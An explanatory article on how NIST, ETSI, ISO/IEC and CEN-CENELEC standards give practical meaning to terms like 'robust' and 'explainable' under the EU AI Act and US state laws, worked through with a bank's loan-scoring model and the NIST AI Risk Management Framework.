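# NIST and ETSI standards for AI, and who decides what "robust", "explainable" and "safe" mean in regulation

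## What NIST, ETSI and the other standards bodies do

Standards bodies publish technical standards, which are documents that set out agreed rules for making, testing or running something. Engineers have long written standards for screw threads, electrical plugs and mobile networks, and since the late 2010s they have also written them for artificial intelligence (AI). The standards bodies that matter most for AI are the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency and not quite a standards body, but companies use its AI guidance much as they use standards. The work of these organisations is unusually important at the moment because legislators have left them much of the job of deciding what AI laws mean in practice.

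### Why legislators write "robust" without a number

Legislators seldom set a numerical threshold when they require an AI system to be "robust". This is reasonable, because one law covers very different products and test methods change faster than parliaments can amend statutes. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act), for example, applies both to software that screens job applicants and to software that helps run an electricity grid, and an error rate that is tolerable in hiring might cause a city-wide blackout. But without a threshold, a company that calls its system robust and a regulator who disagrees can both quote the same sentence of the law.

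They lack an operational definition, which states what to measure or check and what result counts as meeting it. ISO and IEC require something close to this in their rules for drafters. ISO/IEC (2021) allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. For example, a drafter could require a table to have four wooden legs, but ISO and IEC would rather have the drafter state how stable and strong the table must be when tested, and let the maker choose the legs.

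The same rules bar drafters from specifying a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if nobody knows a test that can verify it in a reasonably short time. This is awkward for AI, because agreed tests for some of the words in AI legislation may be a long way off. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists explainability among the topics that need "significant foundational work" before standardisation.

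A bank might build a model to score loan applications, use it on its own customers, and sell it to other lenders in the European Union and the United States. The model has to be robust because applicants mistype their income and go through recessions that aren't in the training data. It has to be secure because somebody will try to game the score or tamper with the data behind it. It also has to be explainable because a refused applicant, and the loan officer who signs the refusal, need a reason they can check.

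An operational definition of robustness for this model might require that changing each applicant's stated income by one per cent, with everything else held constant, alters the decision for fewer than one applicant in a thousand (the figures are invented). A tester can check that in an afternoon, but somebody still has to decide that one in a thousand is good enough and that income is the right thing to vary. The organisations that make such decisions differ considerably in whom they allow to take part.

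### Who belongs to each body, and how it decides

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It does measurement research and writes guidance that private companies don't have to follow. NIST reserves the word "standard" for a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus, and it describes government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many in making such documents. NIST's own guidance needs no vote of members. Staff publish a draft, collect public comments and decide what to change. For example, NIST took comments until 6 October 2026 on a draft framework for evaluating AI systems. NIST also drafts text for formal standards through a pilot scheme called Zero Drafts. It picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, takes comments along the way, and submits the text to a standards body.

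ETSI is a non-profit association under French law, founded in 1988. Companies join in their own name, pay a contribution and send their own people to the technical committees. Membership categories cover manufacturers, network operators, service providers, users, universities, consultancies and government administrations, among others (ETSI, 2026). At the end of 2024 ETSI had 938 members: 767 full members from 41 European countries, 165 associate members from 23 countries elsewhere, and 6 observers. Members try for consensus first, and if they vote, ETSI generally requires 71% of the weighted votes cast. National standards bodies cast the votes on a European Standard, ETSI's weightiest type of document, though company employees may well have written the draft.

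ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work through national members. A US bank that wanted a say in their standards would go through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO. Such national organisations typically represent businesses, consumers, academia and government, according to ETSI's *NSOs Guide*. ISO/IEC (2026), which includes consensus among its principles, put both bodies under a single set of procedures for the first time. Ordinary committee decisions take a simple majority of the participating countries that vote, unless the ISO/IEC rules set another threshold. A joint subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI and has published or is developing dozens of documents. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI.

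In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are also organised by country. Their members are national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees, according to ANSI's *About the European Standards Organizations* (2013), and the EU officially recognises both, along with ETSI, as its standards organisations. Members vote on each European Standard. If the European Commission requested the work, CEN's *Voting policy* requires two counts, one of all members and one of a smaller group. If the counts disagree and discussion doesn't resolve the disagreement, the smaller group decides by weighted vote. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the standards meant to support the AI Act. The fairness of the membership and voting rules it works under is disputed.

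### Reports, specifications, standards and frameworks

These bodies publish many kinds of document, which carry very different weight. ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* describes at least eight kinds for ETSI alone. ETSI has used three of them for AI security, most recently a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). The table lists these three from lightest to heaviest, followed by NIST's kind of document.

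| Type | Who approves it | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Report (TR) | The committee that drafted it | Explanation, no requirements | TR 104 128, a guide to AI security with implementation examples |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The committee that drafted it | Requirements that users need quickly | TS 104 223, AI security requirements, April 2025 |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, by weighted vote after a public enquiry | Requirements that become national standards | EN 304 223, successor to TS 104 223, December 2025 |
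| Framework | NIST, after public comment | Voluntary guidance | AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), 2023 |

Turning the specification into a European Standard took eight months. National standards bodies consulted and voted between 8 September and 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the text on the final day. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI's committee could publish the earlier specification on its own authority, and that specification did not require any country to withdraw conflicting standards.

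The term "technical specification" has slightly different meanings at different standards bodies. ETSI publishes one when users need the document fast. ISO and IEC publish one when a full standard lacks support, when consensus is doubtful, or when the subject is still developing. They also permit competing specifications on the same subject, so a vendor who advertises conformity to an ISO technical specification may have had a choice of them, and a buyer should ask whether there were alternatives.

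NIST's AI RMF is hard to place in this order. No national bodies voted on it and nobody has to follow it, so it has less formal standing than a technical specification, but it has wider influence than many of them. Standards refer to it, and NIST publishes crosswalks, tables that match its clauses to those of other documents. In 2024 NIST was also openly encouraging international standards bodies to incorporate it. Voluntary American guidance can therefore become part of a standard that other countries adopt.

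None of these documents is binding by itself. EU law defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", as quoted in a brochure from 3GPP, a partnership that writes mobile-network standards. A standard becomes binding only when legislation or a contract requires compliance with it. Even when compliance is voluntary, a standard can have legal effect in the EU. If the Commission has requested a European Standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

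### "Shall", "should" and the text around them

ISO, IEC and ETSI give the same fixed meanings to certain verbs in their documents. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a user who deviates from it can no longer claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a user can depart from and still conform. "May" gives permission, while "can" states only that something is possible. None of the three bodies uses "must" for its own requirements. ETSI bans the word except in direct quotation, while ISO and IEC keep it for constraints from outside the document, such as a country's earthquake rules or, in one of their examples, the need of fish to balance salt and water.

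The difference between "shall" and "should" matters a great deal for the bank. Under EN 304 223, it is both a "Developer" and a "System Operator" because it built the model and runs it. It *shall* test the model before deployment. It *should* use independent security testers, and it *should* design the system so that people can easily assess the outputs they are responsible for, for instance by making those outputs explainable. A bank can therefore conform on all three points even if its own staff do the testing and its loan officers don't know why the model turned an applicant down. That bank could truthfully say "We meet the European Standard on AI security", but a customer might think this promises much more than it does.

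A "shall" does not guarantee an operational definition either. The same ETSI standard requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model fail), unexpected inputs and system failure, but it contains no list of attacks and no pass mark. The requirement seems no more precise than "sufficiently strong", the phrase that ISO and IEC forbid their own drafters to use. ETSI's drafting rules call for limiting values wherever a characteristic is quantifiable, so the committee evidently did not treat resistance to attack as quantifiable, or could not agree on a quantity.

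Drafters also classify passages as normative, which a user must follow to claim conformity, or informative, which only help the reader. The same distinction applies to other documents that a standard cites. In ETSI's example, if a test method "shall be as specified in" another document, the relevant part of that document becomes part of the requirements, but if the method "is described in" the other document, a user can conform without reading it.

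ETSI treats definitions as informative, and its rules forbid them from containing requirements. EN 304 223 defines an AI system in the same words as ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI. The shared definition helps engineers know they are discussing the same thing, but it gives them nothing to test. Tests have to come from the standard's provisions or from a document that those provisions make normative.

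EN 304 223 has no normative references. Its 25 informative references include the AI Act, the AI RMF and TS 104 216, ETSI's specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. Because TS 104 216 is only an informative reference, an organisation can claim to meet the standard without having read it.

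## Finding out which documents bind a given system

A bank that meets EN 304 223 in full may still not have met any legal duty. To find out what binds it, the bank has to start with the law and then turn to the standards. For each place where it uses or sells the loan model, it needs to know which duties apply, when they start, and whether the law gives any technical document a role in showing compliance. The answers differ greatly between the European Union and the United States.

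### What the AI Act asks of the loan model

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. The list includes judging the creditworthiness of individual people, which covers the loan model. It would not cover a model that scored only companies or one that only looked for fraud. The bank is the "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank in New York that sells the model to lenders in the EU is also a provider.

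Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system needs, including risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards are supposed to define what level is appropriate. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing the model and for handling problems after the sale. All these duties apply to the loan model from 2 December 2027.

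### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The current request for high-risk AI, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". In effect, the Commission was asking for the operational definitions that the legislators had left out. CEN and CENELEC could have refused, but they had accepted an earlier version in 2023.

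JTC 21 then writes the drafts. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and point out problems early, but do not write the drafts. The committee may reuse international standards whose definitions and aims fit the Act. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit and asked for a separate quality management standard.

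That standard, EN 18286, is the only one to have completed every step, so its dates show how long the remaining steps take. The public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN closed the formal approval vote on 11 June 2026. (CEN and CENELEC had decided in 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip this second vote if the enquiry vote was positive.) Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July.

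Following EN 18286, a European Standard written at the Commission's request, has given providers a presumption of conformity only since 14 October 2026, when its citation in the EU's Official Journal took effect through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced "This standard changes everything" at the end of July, when the Commission still had to check the text against the AI Act and publish the reference.

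### What the presumption of conformity is worth

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the bank follows a cited standard and a regulator doubts the model, the regulator has to show that the model doesn't comply with the law. Without a cited standard, the bank has to show compliance through its own tests and documentation. It may choose to rely on its own evidence even when a standard exists.

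A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, so anyone judging a claim of conformity should first read the annex that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. The bank can't use EN 18286, which covers quality management, to show that its model is robust, because robustness is a separate item in the Commission's request. A company with excellent quality management could still sell a model that rejects people for typing a comma instead of a decimal point.

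EN 18286 matters less for this bank than the announcement suggests. Under Article 17, a financial institution that follows the EU's internal governance rules for its sector meets the quality management duty, except for risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A software company that sold the same model to the same lenders would have to meet the full duty.

The year in a standard's name also matters, because the Commission cited EN 18286:2026 and a later edition will need its own citation. Several editions may follow quickly. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), when a standard is published without a formal vote, JTC 21 is to start revising it immediately. The revised version would incorporate comments from the enquiry.

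If the standards bodies don't deliver, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act calls these rules common specifications, and they carry the same presumption of conformity. Two conditions apply:

- The request to the standards bodies must have failed in some way. They may have refused it or missed the deadline, or they may have produced standards that depart from the request or deal poorly with fundamental rights.
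- The Commission must not have cited a harmonised standard on the subject already, or expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline. To adopt common specifications, the Commission would also have to conclude that harmonised standards won't arrive in reasonable time, which is harder while drafts are moving towards publication. Common specifications are less optional than harmonised standards, because a provider who departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

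### Where the standards stood in late 2026

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, counts one harmonised standard for the Act and describes the rest as still in development. The table shows the four standards that matter most to the bank.

| Document | Subject | Status | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026 | Yes, October 2026 |
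| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development | No |
| prEN 18229, in several parts | Trustworthiness, including logging, transparency and human oversight | In development | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to public enquiry May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | No |

The prefix "pr" in a European standard's number marks a draft. The cover of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, carries a warning that the text may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. A supplier who claimed in 2026 to comply with "EN 18282" was citing a standard that did not exist.

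It isn't yet clear which European document will define "robust". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists three parts of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Other listings have included a part on accuracy and robustness. The Luxembourg sheet covers only "major" documents, so it may have left that part out.

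The cybersecurity standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027, less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires on 28 February. If the drafts slip past that date, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a new one, as it did in 2025.

A JTC 21 document does not necessarily have legal effect. The committee had published 18 documents by July 2026, including a full European Standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists (EN 18274), but the Commission has cited only EN 18286. JTC 21 is also writing a report on how its standards fit together. The report should help newcomers, but following it will not give a presumption of conformity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

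If the bank built its product on another company's large language model, that company would have separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose AI model. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for such models. It refers their makers to a code of practice instead, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

### Why the deadlines moved

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The June 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. There seems to have been some confusion about this deadline, as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides about JTC 21's work, gives it as August 2026.

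The slides also list reasons for the delay: the subject was new and technically complex, agreement among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. These reasons are plausible, and none of them is grounds for expecting the remaining standards to be finished quickly.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support. This would have spared companies from having to comply without standards, but it would also have allowed delays in a technical committee to postpone legal duties.

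The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to fixed dates. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation's preamble lists late standards among the reasons for the delay, along with late common specifications and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

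The dates are fixed, so the bank must comply on 2 December 2027 even if nobody has published a standard for robustness. The preamble says only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in time. A bank that waits for the standard before it starts testing takes a considerable risk.

If the bank lawfully puts the model on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Later copies of the same type and model share the exemption. A lender could buy a copy in 2029 that has never had to meet Articles 9 to 15, so it should ask when the first copy went on sale and what has changed since. The bank's lawyers would want to settle whether retraining the model on each year's customers counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has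 changed.

Missing standards hurt makers of physical products more. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system itself. Only a quality management standard has been cited so far, so probably no manufacturer can do that yet.

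### A European Standard with no law behind it

ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although it is a European Standard on AI security and the Act requires cybersecurity. The Estonian national catalogue has a field for the legislation behind each standard, and the entry for EN 304 223 is "None".

A catalogue entry for prEN 18282, by comparison, names the AI Act but adds "Not Harmonized", meaning that the draft relates to that law but the Commission has not cited it. Catalogues are a quick way to check whether a standard has been cited, but only the Official Journal is conclusive, because catalogues go out of date. An entry for EN 18286 from before October 2026, for example, carries the same "Not Harmonized" label.

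EN 304 223 has no such status because the Commission addressed both of its requests for standards under the AI Act only to CEN and CENELEC. None of the 26 recitals of the 2025 decision gives a reason for leaving ETSI out. Continuity is an obvious factor in the 2025 request, which carried on work that JTC 21 had already begun, but it doesn't explain the choice made in 2023. ETSI's membership is a more likely explanation, because companies hold votes there directly. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission had complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing all the interested parties in a country. This explanation is an inference that the Commission's request does not confirm.

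ETSI's work can still influence the harmonised standards indirectly, because the Commission required CEN and CENELEC to report on how they had taken it into account. A bank that already meets EN 304 223 may have done part of the work for prEN 18282, though it can't claim legal credit for this in advance.

The Digital Omnibus also spells out a second way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and satisfies the relevant conditions there, it counts as meeting the AI Act's requirement. Depending on how the bank sells its model, this could be the more practical route.

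### How NIST guidance gains legal force in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act and no official list of standards that give a presumption of conformity. The bank's firmest duties come from older lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, whatever technology it used. A few states have also attached legal consequences to NIST's voluntary guidance.

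Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The law names NIST's Generative AI Profile, which adapts the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and similar content. That profile is a poor fit for a credit-scoring model, but the law also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks, and the AI RMF itself is the obvious candidate.

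Texas doesn't require anyone to follow NIST, but a company that does has a better defence if it is accused of a violation. This is weaker than the European presumption, which helps a provider from the start. The Texas company still has to persuade the state's attorney general or a court that it "substantially" complied with a document that sets no threshold for compliance. The bank may not need this defence, because a federally insured bank that obeys banking law counts as complying with the Texas ban on discrimination. The NIST clause therefore matters more to software companies that sell to banks.

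Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, went further. It required companies using high-risk AI, including in lending, to run a risk management programme, and it made the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 benchmarks for whether the programme was reasonable. It also offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while otherwise following one of those frameworks. Banks were exempt from these duties if their regulators already examined them under equivalent rules.

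The 2024 wording of Colorado's law is no longer reliable. Before the law took effect, the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 lawmakers turned to replacing it with a narrower one. A company that operates in Colorado needs to check the statute now in force, including whether it mentions NIST at all. Many summaries of the 2024 text still circulate, and a compliance plan based on one could address duties that no longer exist.

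The House of Representatives and the president have also tried to displace state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down, in which case their references to NIST would also lose legal force.

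A lender buying the loan model could still make the AI RMF binding on the bank selling it by writing it into the purchase agreement, and a government agency could do the same through procurement. The US Department of Defense has long used contracts to require defence contractors to follow another NIST document, SP 800-171, when they handle certain sensitive information. But SP 800-171 lists security requirements that an assessor can check one at a time, while the AI RMF is much looser. A contract that says only "the supplier shall follow the NIST AI RMF" leaves both sides to argue later about what following it means. The lender would do better to name the tests it wants, the results it will accept and the records it expects to see.

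## Managing risk with the NIST framework

A bank that agrees to follow the AI RMF commits to working through a list of outcomes and deciding for itself how fully it must achieve most of them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the outcomes under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, Map covers what a system is for and whom it might harm, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. The functions contain 72 numbered subcategories, such as Map 1.5, which covers deciding and documenting risk tolerance.

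An organisation may use all 72 subcategories or only some, and NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. NIST's online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions and records for each subcategory and is also voluntary. Most users would start with Govern, go on to Map, and then move back and forth between the functions. Returning to earlier functions is sensible because tests often show that the first description of a system was wrong.

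### Govern: who answers for the model

Most of the Govern work concerns the bank as a whole. The bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6) and a record of the legal duties that apply to them (Govern 1.1). For the loan model, that record would list the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, if the bank sells in Europe, the AI Act. A chart of roles shows who builds, tests and approves the model (Govern 2.1), and a named executive takes responsibility for decisions about its risks (Govern 2.3). Because the model relies on data from credit bureaus, the bank also needs a written fallback in case a bureau sends wrong data or none (Govern 6.2).

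Under Govern 1.3, the bank sets a procedure for deciding how much of this work each system needs, based on the bank's risk tolerance. A model that predicts how much printer paper the branches will use might need only half a page of documentation, while the loan model goes through the full process.

A US bank will probably have much of this in place already. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in late 2026 not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, but they should manage what it adds to their credit, compliance and operational risks (OCC, 2026). That guidance mainly concerns generative AI and AI agents. For a conventional model like this one, the OCC refers examiners to the model risk principles in Bulletin 2026-13.

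The bank can therefore add the loan model's risks to its existing risk register, a running list of risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using such registers to understand the risks to the whole enterprise.

### Map: what the model is for and whom it can hurt

Next, the bank describes the model's purpose, users and setting (Map 1.1) and the limits of its intended use (Map 3.3). For example, it might write that the model scores applications for personal loans up to $30,000 from people with at least two years of credit history. The bank also documents which kinds of applications the model may score unreliably and how loan officers should use and check its scores (Map 2.2).

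Map 3.2 covers the losses that errors can cause. The bank loses money if the model approves somebody who then defaults. If the model refuses somebody who would have repaid, the bank loses some interest, but the applicant may miss out on a car or a flat. The bank estimates how likely and how severe each impact is (Map 5.1). After this impact assessment, it should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the model. NIST's Playbook also discusses alternatives that don't use AI in its material on Map, and a small lender might find that a one-page points table is enough.

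Mistakes in Map carry over into the tests. Measure 2.6 to 2.12, which cover safety, security, fairness and several other matters, refer back to what the organisation identified in Map. If the organisation overlooks seasonal workers at that stage, whose income arrives in a few months of the year, it has no reason to test the model on them later.

### Measure: from seven characteristics to thirteen subcategories

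NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthiness: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, including control of harmful bias. The bank chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most serious, and records which risks it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). People who did not build the model take part in the assessments (Measure 1.3).

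The 13 subcategories of Measure 2 turn the characteristics into things to evaluate. The table applies these subcategories to the loan model, with examples adapted from *Measure*, the chapter on this function in NIST's Playbook.

| Measure | Characteristic | What the bank does | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | All | Documents its test data, metrics and tools | Test plan |
| 2.2 | All | Protects people who take part in tests, and checks that they resemble real applicants | Consent forms, comparison of the two groups |
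| 2.3 | All | Tests the model in conditions close to real lending | Error rates, list of differences from real use |
| 2.4 | All | Watches the model once it is in use | Monitoring log, alerts |
| 2.5 | Valid and reliable | Shows that the score predicts repayment, and for whom | Validation report with margins of error |
| 2.6 | Safe | Shows that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that the model fails safely | Stress-test results set against the tolerance |
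| 2.7 | Secure and resilient | Has testers attack the model | Attack results, time taken to get past defences |
| 2.8 | Accountable and transparent | Examines whether people can trace and challenge a decision | Audit log, counts of complaints and overrides |
| 2.9 | Explainable and interpretable | Tries out the model's explanations on applicants and loan officers | Model description, results of those trials |
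| 2.10 | Privacy-enhanced | Estimates how easily someone could identify an applicant from the data | Privacy assessment |
| 2.11 | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Compares approvals and errors between groups | Results by group |
| 2.12 | None of the seven | Estimates the energy used in training and running the model | Energy or emissions estimate |
| 2.13 | All | Reviews whether the metrics were any use | Review, with changes to the metrics |

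The AI Act names robustness separately, but the table has no row for it because NIST treats robustness as part of being valid and reliable. The bank's evidence for it therefore belongs under Measure 2.5.

The subcategories also differ in how much they require. Under 2.5 and 2.6, the bank has to demonstrate that the model is valid, reliable and safe. Under 2.7, 2.8, 2.10 and 2.11, it only has to evaluate or examine the issue and document its findings. A bank could find that its model refuses women far more often than men who are equally likely to repay, document this, and still satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11, although the law on lending discrimination would be stricter.

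The choice of metric can decide the result. For fairness, the Playbook offers several metrics, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. In lending, demographic parity compares approval rates between groups, while equal opportunity compares them only among people who would repay. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people. Its approval rates are 80% and 60%, so it fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points, but it passes equal opportunity because it approves everyone in both groups who would repay.

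NIST does not choose between the two metrics. The bank also has trouble measuring equal opportunity, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this, and an auditor should ask how it makes the estimate.

Under the rest of Measure, the bank keeps its evidence up to date. It tracks known and new risks after launch (Measure 3.1), gives refused applicants a way to report problems and appeal (Measure 3.3), and asks lending experts whether the model still performs as intended (Measure 4.2).

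### Manage: what the bank does about the results

Under Manage 1.1, the bank decides whether the model does its job and should go ahead, and records the decision as a signed approval or refusal. It then plans a response to each high-priority risk (Manage 1.3). NIST's options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk.

Suppose the tests show that the model wrongly refuses seasonal workers twice as often as other applicants. The bank could mitigate the risk by sending their applications to a loan officer. It could avoid the risk by taking seasonal workers out of the model's scope, though someone would still have to assess them another way. Transferring the risk to an insurer would do little good, because wrongly refused applicants still wouldn't get loans. The bank could also accept the risk, but the risk register should then show who accepted it and why.

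Manage 1.4 matters most to the lenders who buy the model. It has the bank document the risks to buyers and end users that remain after all this work. A buyer should ask for that document by number, because a supplier who has followed the framework will have it. The bank also needs a way to switch the model off and a person with the authority to do so (Manage 2.4), a plan for monitoring and appeals (Manage 4.1), and a procedure for telling affected people about errors (Manage 4.3).

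### What NIST leaves to the user

None of the 72 subcategories sets a pass mark. NIST wants people to use "human judgment" to choose the metrics for each characteristic and the exact threshold values. The Playbook suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for performance and for differences between groups, but doesn't supply them.

Risk tolerance is also up to the user. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. It tells organisations to follow existing laws and sector guidelines where there are any, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. Two banks could both be following the AI RMF even if one accepts wrongly refusing one good applicant in 20 and the other only one in 200.

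This definition fits a loan model poorly, because the bank sets the tolerance while the applicants bear much of the risk. Under Measure 1.3, the bank consults affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A bank with a high tolerance for wrongful refusals could therefore conclude that it needn't consult the people it refuses.

The third matter that NIST leaves open is how to make trade-offs between the characteristics. It gives the example of predictive accuracy and interpretability. The bank might have to choose between a simple model and a complex one that prevents five more defaults per thousand loans but whose refusals the loan officers can't explain. Privacy and fairness can also conflict. If the bank deletes applicants' personal details to protect their privacy, it may no longer be able to compare results between groups. Analysis can show how large a trade-off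 is, but NIST says that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that the organisation should make it transparently and be able to justify it.

NIST leaves so much open because there is no consensus on how to measure many of these risks, and because the acceptable level of risk varies widely with the use. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. In its roadmap for the AI RMF, NIST lists guidance on trade-offs and on setting reasonable tolerances among its top priorities.

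### How profiles narrow the choices

Profiles are NIST's main way of making the framework more specific. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several types, including use-case profiles, which apply the framework to one setting, such as hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles, which cover a technology or activity that many sectors share. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then compare them to see what work remains. For example, the loan bank might currently compare approval rates between groups once a year and aim to do so monthly, with a fixed limit on the gap.

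NIST does not prescribe a template for these profiles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has written one, the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, in which profile writers include example uses and explain why they chose them. NIST's roadmap lists lending among the sectors that could have a profile, so a group of banks could use one to agree on common metrics and publish them.

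NIST published its best-known profile, on generative AI, in July 2024. According to Alation (2026), a guide from a data management company, the profile added 12 risks that the 2023 framework was not written to cover, with suggested actions under the same four functions. One of the risks is confabulation, in which a model produces false statements that sound confident. If the bank used a language model to write its refusal letters, a letter might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The bank would know from the profile to test for this, but it would still have to decide how many invented reasons per thousand letters were too many.

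A planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, may go further. NIST published a two-page outline of it in April 2026. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, list stringent requirements the profile would address, including deterministic behaviour, explainability, and the ability to degrade gracefully and fail safely. They also want stronger resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life, and steps that users can measure.

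Deterministic behaviour shows how a profile can make testing easier. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can submit one application 1,000 times and look for any difference. Few other terms in the framework are as easy to check. But the profile will only guide operators towards practices "to consider", and progress has been slow. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the profile as a concept note at the end of September 2026.

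### How the process goes wrong

The easiest way to misuse the AI RMF is to fill in a template without setting thresholds. A bank could copy the subcategories into a spreadsheet and write "bias testing completed, results satisfactory" next to Measure 2.11. Nobody could show that this entry was false, because it sets no threshold for an unsatisfactory result. A useful entry would include the metric, the groups, the largest acceptable gap, the result, and what the bank will do if the gap grows.

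A bank can also choose its metrics after seeing the results. Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing any one fairness metric by luck, and the bank tries ten. If the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Metrics computed on the same data are usually related, so the real chance would be lower, but the bank would still have a good chance of finding a metric that makes the model look fair.

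NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements. The Playbook's best protection against this is in Measure 1.1, which suggests documenting how the organisation selected its metrics, including those it considered and didn't use. This helps only if the bank wrote the record before the test. An auditor should be suspicious if the thresholds are dated later than the results.

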